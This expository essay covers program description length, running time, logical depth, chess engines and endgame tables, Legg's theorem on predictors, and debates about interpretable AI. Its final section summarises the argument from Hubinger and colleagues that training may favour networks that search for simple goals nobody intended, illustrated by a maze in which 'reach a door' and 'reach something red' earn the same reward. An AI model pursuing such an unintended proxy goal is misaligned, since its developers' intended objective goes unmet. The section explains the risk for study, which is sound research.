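A cryptographic pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string that no fast procedure can tell from coin tosses. A procedure is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length, k. Such a procedure may do slightly better than chance, but its advantage must shrink faster than 1/kᶜ for every number c. Finzi and colleagues explain that this is equivalent to no fast predictor being able to guess the string's next bit noticeably better than chance. Nobody has proved that such generators exist. Their existence depends on that of one-way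 functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography also relies on the assumption that these functions exist.

JAX, a software library for numerical computing, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Anyone with the seed can compute the billionth number without computing the ones before it. In this case the short description is quick to run, so predicting a number doesn't require a shortcut.

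Suppose someone knows exactly how a generator works but lacks its 256-bit seed. A predictor with unlimited computing power could track all 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds and predict whichever bit most of the remaining seeds would produce. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of those seeds, so it would make at most 256 mistakes. A person testing a trillion seeds a second would need more than 10⁵⁷ years to try them all. Without a better method, that person will guess about half the bits correctly, and watching more of the output will not help.

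Measured by description length, the person knows almost everything about the program's origin. If the generator's code is 10,000 bits long, they are missing only 256 bits, or about 2.5% of the description. But without those 256 bits, they cannot predict the next bit at all.

### Having the description but not the answer

Stephen Wolfram's Rule 30 is an example with no secret in it. It is an elementary cellular automaton, in which a row of black and white cells changes step by step. A fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Those three cells can have eight colour combinations, so eight bits specify a rule. Under Rule 30, a cell's next colour is black if only its left neighbour is black, or if its left neighbour is white and at least one of the other two cells is black. Writing black as 1 and starting from a single black cell, the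 first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1 and continues in a way that looks random.

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method gives its result much faster than carrying out the steps. Rule 15 is reducible. At each step, every cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. Over 48 steps the reversals cancel out, so anyone who notices this can find a cell's colour without running the steps, by looking at the starting colour of the cell 48 places to its left.

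Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of 48 steps on a row of 64 cells, starting from random rows. The models soon predicted Rule 15 as well as possible but made no progress on Rule 30. They improved slowly on Rule 54, which produces a mixture of regular and irregular patterns, for as long as training continued. The rules differ in how much of the computation a predictor can skip. Neither the length of the description nor the total amount of computation explains the difference in results, because all three rules take eight bits to state and 3,072 cell updates to run.

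This is evidence that Rule 30 is irreducible, but not proof, since a shortcut might exist that these models could not learn. Even if Rule 30 is irreducible, anyone who can run it at this size can predict it perfectly, because an ordinary computer makes 3,072 updates in a tiny fraction of a second. Irreducibility is a problem for those who are slower than the process or who need the answer in advance.

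Hiding part of the starting row means the models must again find the description. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran Rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells but hid h of the starting cells from the models. The computation needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the models were in effect trying all 2ʰ ways of filling in the hidden cells and discarding those that conflicted with the cells already revealed.

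Some questions about a program's behaviour have no time limit, such as whether it will ever stop, and running the program may not answer them. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program of a few lines can check these numbers in order and stop at the first exception. Predicting whether it will ever stop means settling the conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to do since 1742. Running the program will eventually reveal an exception if there is one, but it can't show that there is none.

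The halting problem is the general version of this. Suppose a program could determine, for any program and input, whether the run ever ends. Then someone could write another program that applies this test to itself, runs forever if the test predicts that it will stop, and stops otherwise. The test would be wrong either way, so no such test exists. The impossibility concerns predictions about all future time, or a general shortcut to them. Anyone can still find out what a program will do in its first million steps by running it for a million steps.

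Short programs can also run for an extremely long time before they stop. The Busy Beaver function, BB(k), is the largest number of steps that any k-bit program takes before halting. If a computable formula gave an upper limit on BB(k), one could find out whether any k-bit program halts by running it for that many steps, because a program still running at the limit would never stop. That would solve the halting problem, so no such formula exists, and BB(k) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

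### What running time records about the past

The physicist Charles Bennett defined an object's logical depth as, roughly, the running time of the shortest program that produces it. Deep objects have short descriptions but take a long time to produce from them. A string of a million 1s is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A string of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the string and prints it.

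Bennett (2018), in *Occam’s Razor, Boltzmann’s Brain and Wigner’s Friend*, gives a more careful definition, because a program one bit longer than the shortest might run a billion times faster:

D_s(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − |p\*| < s }

Here T(p) is the number of steps that p takes, and p\* is the shortest program that outputs p itself. The condition excludes any program that could be shortened by s bits or more. The network of Steven Byrnes's imagined chess player takes 8 billion bits to write out, while its training code takes 400,000 bits and a year of computing. A program that contains the whole network and prints it is fast, but the training code could generate that program, so it is compressible by almost 8 billion bits and does not meet the condition. The network is deep if every program that meets the condition takes a long time to run. Nobody knows whether this is true,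 because a much quicker training method of similar length may exist.

Bennett interprets an object's depth as the plausible amount of computational work that went into making it. Depth therefore indicates how long the process that made the object probably took, which K does not. In Bennett's example, a cellular automaton starts from a simple pattern, and the depth of its state at first increases with the time it has actually run.

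The inference from depth to history can fail in both directions. If Bennett's automaton runs for an enormous, arbitrary number of steps after it has settled down, its typical state is shallow again, despite its long history. A row of 1,000 cells has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so the number of steps could take about 1,000 bits to write down. Describing the state by its true history would then take as many bits as writing out the state. Conversely, a state that appears to have a long history may be a rare accident. In the extreme case, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain, random motion assembles a working brain with false memories.

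Depth is also different from difficulty of prediction. A pseudorandom generator and its seed produce their output quickly, so the output is shallow, assuming nothing much shorter describes it. But it is unpredictable without the seed. Even if the chess network is deep, anyone who has it can compute its next move in about a second. The 400,000-bit description requires a year of computing before it yields a single move, so the 8-billion-bit description is far more useful for predicting a game.

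### Counting time as well as length

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds a charge for time. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, give it as

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }

Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to Kt. If Byrnes's year of training runs at a trillion steps a second, it takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ steps, which adds about 65 bits. The chess network's Kt is therefore at most about 400,065 bits, compared with just over 8 billion for printing the network directly. The year of training accounts for less than 0.02% of the smaller figure.

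The logarithm makes more sense when Kt is read as a measure of search time. Levin described a search that runs all programs side by side and gives a program of L bits a share 2⁻ᴸ of the time. A program that needs t steps then finishes after about 2ᴸ × t steps of the whole search, and the logarithm of that is L + log₂ t. So Kt measures how long a systematic search takes to find the object, provided that the searcher can recognise it. For the chess network, this would be up to about 2⁴⁰⁰'⁰⁶⁵ steps. Someone who already has the training code needs only the year it takes to run it.

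This is a much stronger case for knowing a program's origin than description length alone provides. The training code gives a predictor with unlimited computing power at most 400,000 bits of information. But if a predictor has limited computing power and no better way to find the code than searching for it, being given the code reduces the task from a search that could never finish to a year's work.

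Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior applies a similar penalty for running time to Solomonoff's weights. It is a probability distribution over strings. In Herrmann and Schmidhuber's formula, a program of L bits that prints x in t steps contributes 2⁻²ᴸ/t to the probability of x. Suppose two programs print x, one with 100 bits in 2⁵⁰ steps and the other with 120 bits in 2⁵ steps. Solomonoff's weighting favours the shorter program by a factor of about a million, while the speed prior favours the faster one by a factor of 32.

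The speed prior is an improvement if quick processes produce most of the data a predictor receives, because it gives more weight to explanations that run quickly. But it greatly reduces the weight on the true explanation when a slow process produced the data, as with a chess network trained for a year.

### What a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues build the limit into the definition of information. Let X be some random data, such as the output of a generator with a random seed, and let T be a limit on computing time. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the possible data and produce samples within T steps, take the one that minimises

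|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The best program for data X minimizes the sum of its own length and the average number of bits needed to encode X using the program. The program's length is the epiplexity of X, which measures the usable structure in X. The average number of bits is the time-bounded entropy of X, which measures what still looks random.

For a pseudorandom generator, they prove that almost all of the output looks random to a fast observer, and that the epiplexity stays close to a small constant. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, such an observer sees about a million bits of randomness, although the seed contained only 256 random bits. The theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, so it does not guarantee this for any particular seed length. In the experiment with the three cellular automata, Rule 15 had little entropy or epiplexity, Rule 30 had a lot of entropy and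 almost no epiplexity, and Rule 54 had a good deal of both.

Another experiment with Rule 54 compared a network that predicted the final row directly with one that worked through the intermediate rows. With little computing, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity grew as computing increased. Above a certain amount of computing, the step-by-step network suddenly did better and the epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the step-by-step network had probably learned the simple rule and was applying it repeatedly, while the direct network had learned facts about gliders (patterns that travel along the row) and what happens when they collide. They infer this from the sizes and scores, without having inspected the networks.

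If they are right, the best program for predicting data in limited time can be longer than the program that produced the data. Someone who knows that Rule 54 generated a row but doesn't have time to run the rule also needs the facts about gliders, even though a predictor with unlimited time could derive them all from the rule's eight bits.

The direction of inference also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games with the moves first and the final position last, and others on the same games with the final position first. The second order is harder because the model must work out the moves from the position, rather than simply follow them to the position. With enough computing power, the models trained on the harder order predicted the data less accurately but learned more structure from it, and they were later better at judging which side was ahead.

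These epiplexity figures are estimates from particular neural networks, so a better learner might change them. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data grows without limit as the data get larger, but they guarantee only logarithmic growth.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber study how the shortest description of a string shrinks as the time limit increases. They write Kʳ(x) for the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x within r steps, and they call the graph of Kʳ(x) against r the string's complexity–runtime profile. For the chess network, the profile starts near 8 billion bits and falls to 400,000 bits or less by the time r reaches a year of computing. They ask whether the profile up to a given r can be used to predict whether it will drop again.

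They conclude that the time since the last drop matters most. They measure time on a scale where position i stands for BB(i) steps. If the last drop was at position 100 and the observer has followed the profile to position 120, the probability of another drop is about 2⁻²⁰. This holds whether strings occur with Solomonoff's probabilities or with probabilities that depend only on their length, but the size of any further drop depends on which probabilities are used. If the shortest description so far is 1,000 bits, a further drop would shorten it by about 440 bits on average under Solomonoff's probabilities, but by only about two under the length-based ones. Under the speed prior, the probability of any further drop is practically zero.

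The 2⁻²⁰ is only approximate, because the theorem allows an error factor as large as some power of the string's length. Nobody could wait for BB(120) steps, either. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that such times are mostly out of physical reach, but they report the same trends at realistic running times in experiments with three simple computing systems.

A more serious difficulty is that Kʳ(x) depends on which short programs exist, whether or not anybody can find them. The profile of a million pseudorandom bits drops almost immediately, because the generator and its seed are short and the generator runs fast, but an observer without the seed sees no drop. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-calibrated learner will stay close to the ideal profile, which is false in this case. Learning the seed would shorten the observer's description by nearly a million bits, and nothing in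 the observer's earlier progress would have suggested it.

### Long programs that are easy to predict

A program can also have a very long description and still be easy to predict. Suppose a program takes a whole number below 2⁶⁴ and reports whether it is odd or even, but gives the wrong answer for a million numbers that its maker picked at random. The list of exceptions has no pattern, so describing the program exactly takes about 45 million bits. Yet someone who ignores the list and predicts that the program will always answer correctly will be wrong only about once in 18 trillion randomly chosen inputs.

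Nearly all of that program's description concerns behaviour that almost never occurs. How much the list of exceptions matters depends on where the inputs come from. Someone who had the list could choose an exception every time, and the simple prediction would then always fail.

A long description also matters less if the question is about an average. A program that contains a million coin tosses and prints them has a K of about a million bits, and nobody can predict the next toss without having the list. But the number of heads will almost certainly be between 498,000 and 502,000. Averages are also predictable in many chaotic systems, even though small differences in the starting state soon make exact forecasts impossible. Finzi and colleagues note that a limited observer can still learn how often such a system visits each kind of state.

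One of Aaronson's readers proposed using averages in this way to give random strings a simple description. If each digit is replaced by the average of its n neighbours, a random string becomes an almost uniform grey, with variations of about 1/√n. Aaronson replied with a string made by taking any text written in 0s and 1s and replacing each 0 with 01 and each 1 with 10. Half the digits are 1s throughout, whatever the text, so predicting that proportion correctly gives no information about the text. Aaronson added that someone who knows how the string was made can choose a better average. Counting the pairs that begin with 1, for example, gives the number of 1s in the original text.

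## Does a simple goal imply a simple program?

"Win at chess" is a short goal, and a short program can achieve it. The program works out every possible continuation to the end of the game, scores positions by the same minimax rule as Shah's tic-tac-toe player, and picks a move with the best score. The code needs little more than the rules of chess. It would play perfectly, but no computer could finish running it from the opening position.

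### The case for yes

Michele Campolo's argument is a general version of this. Campolo treats a policy as a list with one action for each observation. Most such lists have no pattern, so their shortest descriptions are about as long as the lists. But suppose that a procedure p reads some data D about the environment and outputs a reward function, and that an ideal training algorithm RL turns the reward function into the policy π that earns the most reward. Then

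K(π|D) ≤ K(RL) + K(p) + c

and nothing on the right-hand side grows with the environment.

In Campolo's example, the exit of a maze gives a reward of 1 and every other square gives a small penalty. For a maze of a million squares, a list of which direction to move from each square takes about 2 million bits, at two bits per square. A program that finds the shortest route from any square might take 8,000 bits. For a maze of ten million squares, the list grows to 20 million bits, while the program stays the same.

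The reward has to be simple for this to work. Any policy earns the most reward under a rule that gives 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for any other, but that rule has to list all of the policy's actions. Campolo therefore treats a reward function that is simple compared with the environment as a sign that a program has a goal. A short description of the policy is not enough on its own. Campolo agreed with a commenter that a policy of always choosing the same action has a very short description but no obvious goal.

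The argument also depends on being given D, which in a maze is the layout. If a maze has exactly one route between any two squares, the directions from every square to the exit reveal every passage. For a typical random maze of this kind with a million squares, describing the policy without being given the maze takes about 1.7 million bits. The goal is still simple, but nearly all the information in the policy comes from the maze. Chess is a favourable case for Campolo because its D, the rules, is also short.

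Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends the case to goals in general. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts out with no information about its environment and chooses its actions to maximise its expected total reward. In round k of m, it picks

aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_eₖ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−|q|)

Here a is an action, and e is what the agent then observes, including a reward r. The last sum covers every program q that would output the observations e₁…eₘ in response to the actions a₁…aₘ, with each program given Solomonoff's weight 2^(−|q|). AIXI plans ahead to the last round and weights each possible future by the total weight of the programs that would produce it.

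The definition of AIXI fits on one line whatever the environment, but it isn't a program, because no computer can calculate Solomonoff's weights. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to a chosen length and limits their running time. AIXItl is also short, but each extra bit of permitted length doubles the computation needed for every action.

### What Campolo and Byrnes were measuring

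In the exchange where he gave his three byte counts, Steven Byrnes objected that only a search-based chess program is about as simple as its goal. Reinforcement learning with the same goal produces a network that contains a lot of information about which arrangements of pieces are good. "Win at chess" seemed to him much simpler than the calculations of a million-parameter network.

Campolo was measuring description length, while Byrnes was measuring the size of what runs during a game, so Byrnes accepted that his objection didn't apply to Campolo's claim. He noted that by Campolo's measure the difference between searching and not searching hardly matters, since you could always train a network on a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of a search-based program's answers. Byrnes's own distinction is whether a program compares alternatives, however many steps it takes. An ordinary image classifier processes an image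 in many stages but never compares alternatives. A search-based classifier would try out different models of how the image might have arisen and keep the one that explained it best.

The two were also describing different players. Campolo's ideal training algorithm always finds the best policy, so its chess player is perfect. A real training run produces a player that still makes mistakes, and the goal doesn't specify which ones. Two runs with the same reward rule but different seeds can lose different games. A simple goal therefore guarantees a short description only for the ideal player.

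### Exchanging size for speed in chess

Chess programmers have traded size for running time for decades, so there are real figures for Byrnes's measure. Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. The Stockfish team reports in its announcement *Stockfish 18* that its program, the strongest available, can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Visiting every legal position once at that speed would take about 3 × 10²⁸ years.

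Endgame tables record, in advance, the result of perfect play for every chess position with few enough pieces. Their makers start from checkmates and work backwards. The programmers Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the tables for seven pieces in 2018, after five months of computing. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the tables cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions and take up 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. At the same number of bits per position, a table for the whole game would be about 10³⁰ times as large.

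Even adding an eighth piece is difficult. De Man, writing as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (2026), has written a program that can build eight-piece tables on a powerful home computer. He estimates that the full set would take 1.5 to 2 petabytes, roughly a hundred times as much as the seven-piece set, and doesn't expect it soon, "if ever". One of his first two tables, for four knights against two rooks, took under six hours to build, but the largest would take weeks. He thinks the real difficulty is finding someone to host the files.

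The description of all these tables is short, since anyone with the generating program can rebuild them. Storing the tables in terabytes saves time, and the space needed depends on how much time one wants to save. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues measured this in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data* for tables of results with up to five pieces. Uncompressed, the tables take about 113,000 MiB. De Man's Syzygy format takes 378 MiB, about 300 times less, but looking up a position takes 13 times as long. Syzygy saves some of the space by doing a little search during lookup. Where a capture is possible, it often stores something other than the true result and works out the true one from the captures.

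Saving memory doesn't always slow lookups by the same amount, though. Gomboc and colleagues also stored the tables as decision diagrams, which are charts of yes-or-no questions about a position, with any repeated parts stored only once. The diagrams took up 786 MiB, and looking up a position took only 23% longer than in the uncompressed tables.

ChessBase's *The world's smallest chess engines* describes a chess program with 672 bytes of code for the Sinclair ZX81 home computer. A much stronger program, kz04px's *4ku*, fits into 3,937 bytes in its smallest version. That version is compressed source code, which a compiler turns into a working program at launch. The byte count leaves out the compiler, much as K leaves out the interpreter for the chosen language.

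Reports of 4ku's strength differ. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91%. Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k* credits 4ku with over 3000. Masaitis, in *4ku 3.0*, reports that an earlier version was rated 2692 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) and that the new one was about 167 points stronger in games against it, which suggests a rating closer to 2860. One reader of that announcement complained that the program sometimes failed to win with king and queen against a lone king, which human beginners learn to do. A small table is enough for perfect play in that ending, but it would not fit in a 4,096-byte program.

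Stockfish combines search with a neural network that evaluates positions. The network is around 150 megabytes, according to the developers' notes in *official stockfish pre release* (2025). *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's CCRL rating on 19 April 2026 as 3652. Stockfish 19, a newer version listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026), gained up to 44 points over version 18 in the Stockfish team's own tests. The team trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by the network of a rival program, Leela Chess Zero.

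File sizes are again only upper bounds on description length. In June 2023, a change recorded by Next Chess Move cut Stockfish's network from 70 MiB to 39 MiB without altering its play.

Some networks play chess without searching ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in the positions of 10 million human games, taking 50 milliseconds per move, or about 24 years of computing in total. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the scores. The largest, with 270 million parameters, plays the legal move with the highest predicted score. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans.

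The network did more than look up stored answers. It solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, though only 1.33% of their starting positions were in the training data. But it didn't fully match its teacher. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2299 and the 50-millisecond Stockfish was rated 2711. Search also helped programs that already had a good network. Leela's rating in the tournament was 2292 when it played the move its network preferred, and 2858 when it used the network to guide 400 steps of search.

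A better design can reduce both a network's size and the computation it needs. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) changed how the network represents the relations between squares, because a bishop may depend more on a distant square on its diagonal than on the square next to it. Their 243-million-parameter network was rated 2347, slightly above that of Ruoss and colleagues, and used about a thirtieth of the computation per move. A 6-million-parameter network was rated 2105, compared with 1620 for AlphaZero's 27.6-million-parameter network when it also played its highest-ranked move without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) described a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search.

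| Program | What it stores | How it chooses a move |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive minimax | A few thousand bytes | Examines every continuation, which no computer could finish |
| 4ku, smallest version | 3,937 bytes | Searches some way ahead |
| Stockfish | Its code and a network of about 150 MB | Searches up to 500 million positions a second |
| Monroe and Chalmers' largest network | 243 million parameters | Evaluates the position once, in about 13 billion operations |
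| Seven-piece tables | 18.4 TB | Looks up the answer, if at most seven pieces remain |

Stored knowledge can also succeed where a great deal of search fails. In one game between Leela and Stockfish, Leela built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated its position as easily winning. Monroe and Chalmers' network gave a draw a 76% chance without any search, and the game was drawn. (The Stockfish team reports that version 18 evaluates fortresses much better.) Exhaustive search would also have found the draw, because it follows from the rules of chess. The network had stored a usable summary of some of the rules' consequences.

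### A simple goal that no simple program can achieve

Chess programs are large only because they have limited time to choose a move. But in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg found a simple goal that no simple program can achieve, even with unlimited time.

Legg considers programs that read the first bits of a sequence and guess the next one. Each must always produce a guess, but may take as long as it likes. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, so that from some point on every guess is right. The goal is to learn every sequence of complexity at most n, meaning every infinite sequence that some program of n bits or fewer prints. Legg's theorem is that any predictor p that achieves this satisfies

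K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p.

The proof uses a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of p's guess, the same kind that computable versions of Solomonoff's method fail to predict. If p always guesses that the last bit will repeat, and starts by guessing 0, the sequence is 101010…. A program can print such a sequence using only a copy of p and a few extra lines, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c. Since p never learns the sequence, if p learns every sequence of complexity at most n, this one must have a complexity above n, so K(p) + c must also be greater than n. Solomonoff's method is exempt from the theorem only because no computer can run it.

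Legg also shows that the bound is nearly exact by describing a predictor that achieves the goal and is about n bits long, plus a logarithmic term. It contains h, the number of programs of n bits or fewer that print an infinite sequence. To guess bit k + 1, it runs all programs of n bits or fewer in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, then picks one that matches the first k bits of the data and guesses the bit it printed next. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that never stop printing get that far, and those that print a different sequence have already disagreed with the data. Since h can be almost as large as 2ⁿ⁺¹, writing it down takes about n bits.

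Nearly all the complexity of this predictor is therefore information about which programs keep printing forever. No general method can calculate h, and the predictor can't learn it from the sequence it receives. This information is very different from what a chess network or a language model learns from its training data.

Legg's theorem applies only to predictors that learn every sequence up to the complexity limit. A simple program can still learn some complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 is about as simple as a program can be, and it learns any sequence that consists of a billion random bits followed by zeros forever. One participant in a 2025 debate about AI took Legg to have proved that a learner can predict complex sequences only by being as complex as they are, but Legg's own paper rules this out.

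Nobody is likely to meet a sequence that requires a complex predictor. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps, for all n from some point on. For the 100th bit, that allows about 10³⁰ steps, which would take 40 billion years at a trillion steps a second. Any process that delivers its results within a human lifetime is well within that limit. But the predictor is too slow to use, since it tries all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, and the result puts no bound on how many mistakes it makes before it learns the sequence.

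Practical predictors and the processes they predict both have limited time, but Legg notes that the theorem still holds if the measure of complexity includes running time. The program that defeats a fast, short predictor only has to run that predictor and flip its answers, so it is nearly as fast and short. A predictor that has to predict every source of some size and speed must therefore be larger or slower than those sources. The theorem doesn't tell us how large a good predictor of chess moves or English text has to be, because such a predictor doesn't need to predict every source.

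The paper also shows that, for any given system of axioms, there is a limit on n beyond which no one can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity at most n. Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a predictor, then print it. The predictor's K would then be little more than the length of n written out, which contradicts the theorem. Legg estimates the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and language.

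### What a purpose leaves out

Short goals can also lead to behaviour that looks complicated, even when the program is simple. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram argues that describing a system's purpose means summarising part of what it does. If the purpose has a simple description, so does that part, but the rest of the behaviour may not have one.

Wolfram thinks traditional engineering makes it hard to see that a simple goal can require complex behaviour. Engineers usually build things from parts whose behaviour a simple formula predicts, so most machines look simple and often just repeat the same motion. Wolfram found small systems in which only fairly complex behaviour could satisfy a simple constraint, and he expects advanced technology to be full of such cases. If so, we couldn't recognise purposeful objects by their simplicity. It is already hard to tell which features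 of Stonehenge were meant to have a purpose.

The endgame tables show that a simple purpose can have a complicated result. According to revoof, White can force a winning capture in one seven-piece position, but Black can delay it for 1,034 half-moves. "White is trying to win" accurately summarizes the outcome but gives almost no guidance about the moves before it. A program of a few thousand bytes nevertheless determines all of those moves, given a rule for breaking ties.

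A simple goal may determine every output without determining how a program computes them. For example, one line of code can add two numbers from 0 to 112 and take the remainder on division by 113. A complete table of the 12,769 answers would give the same outputs, but takes about 89,000 bits. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30% of the pairs, and it eventually answered the others correctly too. At 32 bits per parameter, the network takes about 7 million bits, far more than the table.

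Nanda and colleagues found that the network did not add and then divide. It had learned to treat the numbers as angles. On an ordinary clock face, one can add 9 and 7 by starting at 9 and turning the hand a further seven hours, to 4. The network did something similar on a circle with 113 positions. It represented each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), for a few different frequencies w, and combined them using school trigonometry:

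cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

It then scored each possible answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the frequencies. This sum is largest when c is the correct remainder.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), found that other networks trained on the same kind of problem, which they called "pizza" networks, average the two points on the circle instead of adding the angles. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the point halfway between 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on a twelve-hour clock, so the network has to divide the circle into slices and give opposite slices, such as those at 2 and 8, the same answer.

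Averaging works badly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because the halfway point is then close to the centre and has no clear direction. Using several frequencies helps, since two numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another. The clock method doesn't have this problem. A clock network and a pizza network can therefore give the same answer to every question but differ in how far they score it above the other answers. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several methods at once. Someone who knew only the goal, or even the full table of answers, couldn't have told which method a network used and probably wouldn't have guessed either one.

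### Does the complexity come from the world or from training?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have often complained that modern AI consists of "giant inscrutable matrices", and implied that researchers should look for something easier to understand. In August 2025, Steven Byrnes started an online debate by asking whether capable AI could have been anything else.

Byrnes asked whether a fact such as "tires are usually black" would be written directly into an AI's source code. If so, the code would be horribly complicated, because there are so many such facts. If not, the code must define an algorithm that learns them. That algorithm might well be short and clear, but so was the learning algorithm for GPT-3, an early large language model that Yudkowsky always counted as inscrutable.

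In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), 1a3orn had already argued that networks are hard to interpret because of what they learn, not because they are made of matrices. Any system that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would have to represent a great deal of what people write about, and 1a3orn confidently predicts that it would be hard to interpret at first. Matrices may even be the best option available. Biological neurons are harder to follow because they fire at irregular times, and even measuring the strength of a connection between them can be difficult.

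In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth suspects that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence exists, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He thinks this partly because a fully compressed object always looks like noise, since any visible pattern would allow further compression. This may be true of an ideal learner, but present networks are far from fully compressed. Qiu and colleagues needed only about one bit per parameter to describe language models that behaved much like the originals, compared with the 16 or 32 bits usually used to store each parameter.

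Wyeth also appeals to Legg's theorem. He says that a transformer's training algorithm is fairly simple, but that the trained model, which is what people compare with Solomonoff's method, is very complicated. The trained model's complexity is consistent with the theorem but doesn't follow from it. A language model's complexity comes mostly from its training data, and the theorem doesn't establish how much complexity predicting text requires.

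Several people who replied to Byrnes separated the facts an AI has learned from the way it stores and uses them. One thought it would have been reasonable to hope for a learning algorithm that put its concepts into a known format, even if it learned a billion concepts. Another imagined a design with separate parts for forming beliefs, choosing actions and scoring the results, so that engineers could prove things about the whole system without reading every belief. A third would accept a model of the world that people couldn't understand, as long as they could read the system's values.

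The examples from chess and arithmetic support this separation. The seven-piece endgame tables take up 18.4 terabytes, but a program uses them simply by looking up a position and reading off the result. So a program can be very large without being hard to understand. Modular addition involves almost no complexity from the world, yet training still produced a network that took expert work to decipher. The world's complexity explains why a capable program must contain a lot of information, but not why that information should be so hard to read. At least some of that difficulty comes from the training method.

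It is less clear that any other method would have worked. One participant compared the problem to computer security, where engineers get reliable software by restricting how they write it, not by trying to secure an arbitrary program afterwards. Even very simple programs can be hard to analyze. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has proved it. On this view, people should use methods that never produce programs that contain such problems.

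The history of AI suggests that such restrictions make systems much less capable. Another participant recalled the expert systems of the 1980s, whose builders wrote knowledge down as definitions and rules, and Cyc, a long-running project to do the same for common sense. People could read these systems, but systems based on linear algebra overtook them in language, vision and classification. Their failure shows that writing rules by hand was a poor way to get a capable program. A learning algorithm might still store what it learns in a readable form, but nobody has yet built a readable system of comparable ability.

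Wyeth doubts that a short algorithm would be safer, because it might not be any clearer what the finished system was optimising. Language models already have a simple training objective, to assign high probability to the next token of a text, but it doesn't follow that the trained network has that goal.

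## Does training favour programs with simple goals?

Even if a trained network need not adopt its training objective as a goal, some writers on AI safety think one can say in advance which goals training is likely to produce. Their argument has three steps:

1. When several algorithms score equally well in training, training favours the simpler ones.
2. A program that searches for ways to achieve a goal can be a simple algorithm, and the simpler its goal, the simpler the program.
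3. Training therefore favours simple goals, including ones that nobody intended.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue for versions of all three, with many caveats. They say that a program has a goal only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well by a rule represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but has no goal in this sense, because only its designer did any searching. Shah's minimax program does have a goal by this definition, but his lookup table doesn't.

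For step 1, they point out that many training methods penalise complexity directly, for example by making different parts of a network share parameters. Even without such a penalty, networks tend to fit simple functions to their data. They illustrate step 2 with a maze. As in Campolo's example, a general solver is shorter than a list of turns, so if the pressure for short descriptions is strong enough, training on a single maze might produce a program that can solve any maze. A penalty on running time should have the opposite effect, because looking up an answer is quicker than searching for it.

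Training mostly checks a program's outputs, not its goal, and step 3 depends on this. If every door in the training mazes is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. Many other goals will fit too, and some are probably simpler than the intended one. If the intended goal takes 30 bits to state, about a billion strings are shorter, and the developers would need training examples that rule out every one that states a rival goal. Hubinger and colleagues note that ruling out these rivals gets exponentially harder as the intended goal gets more complex.

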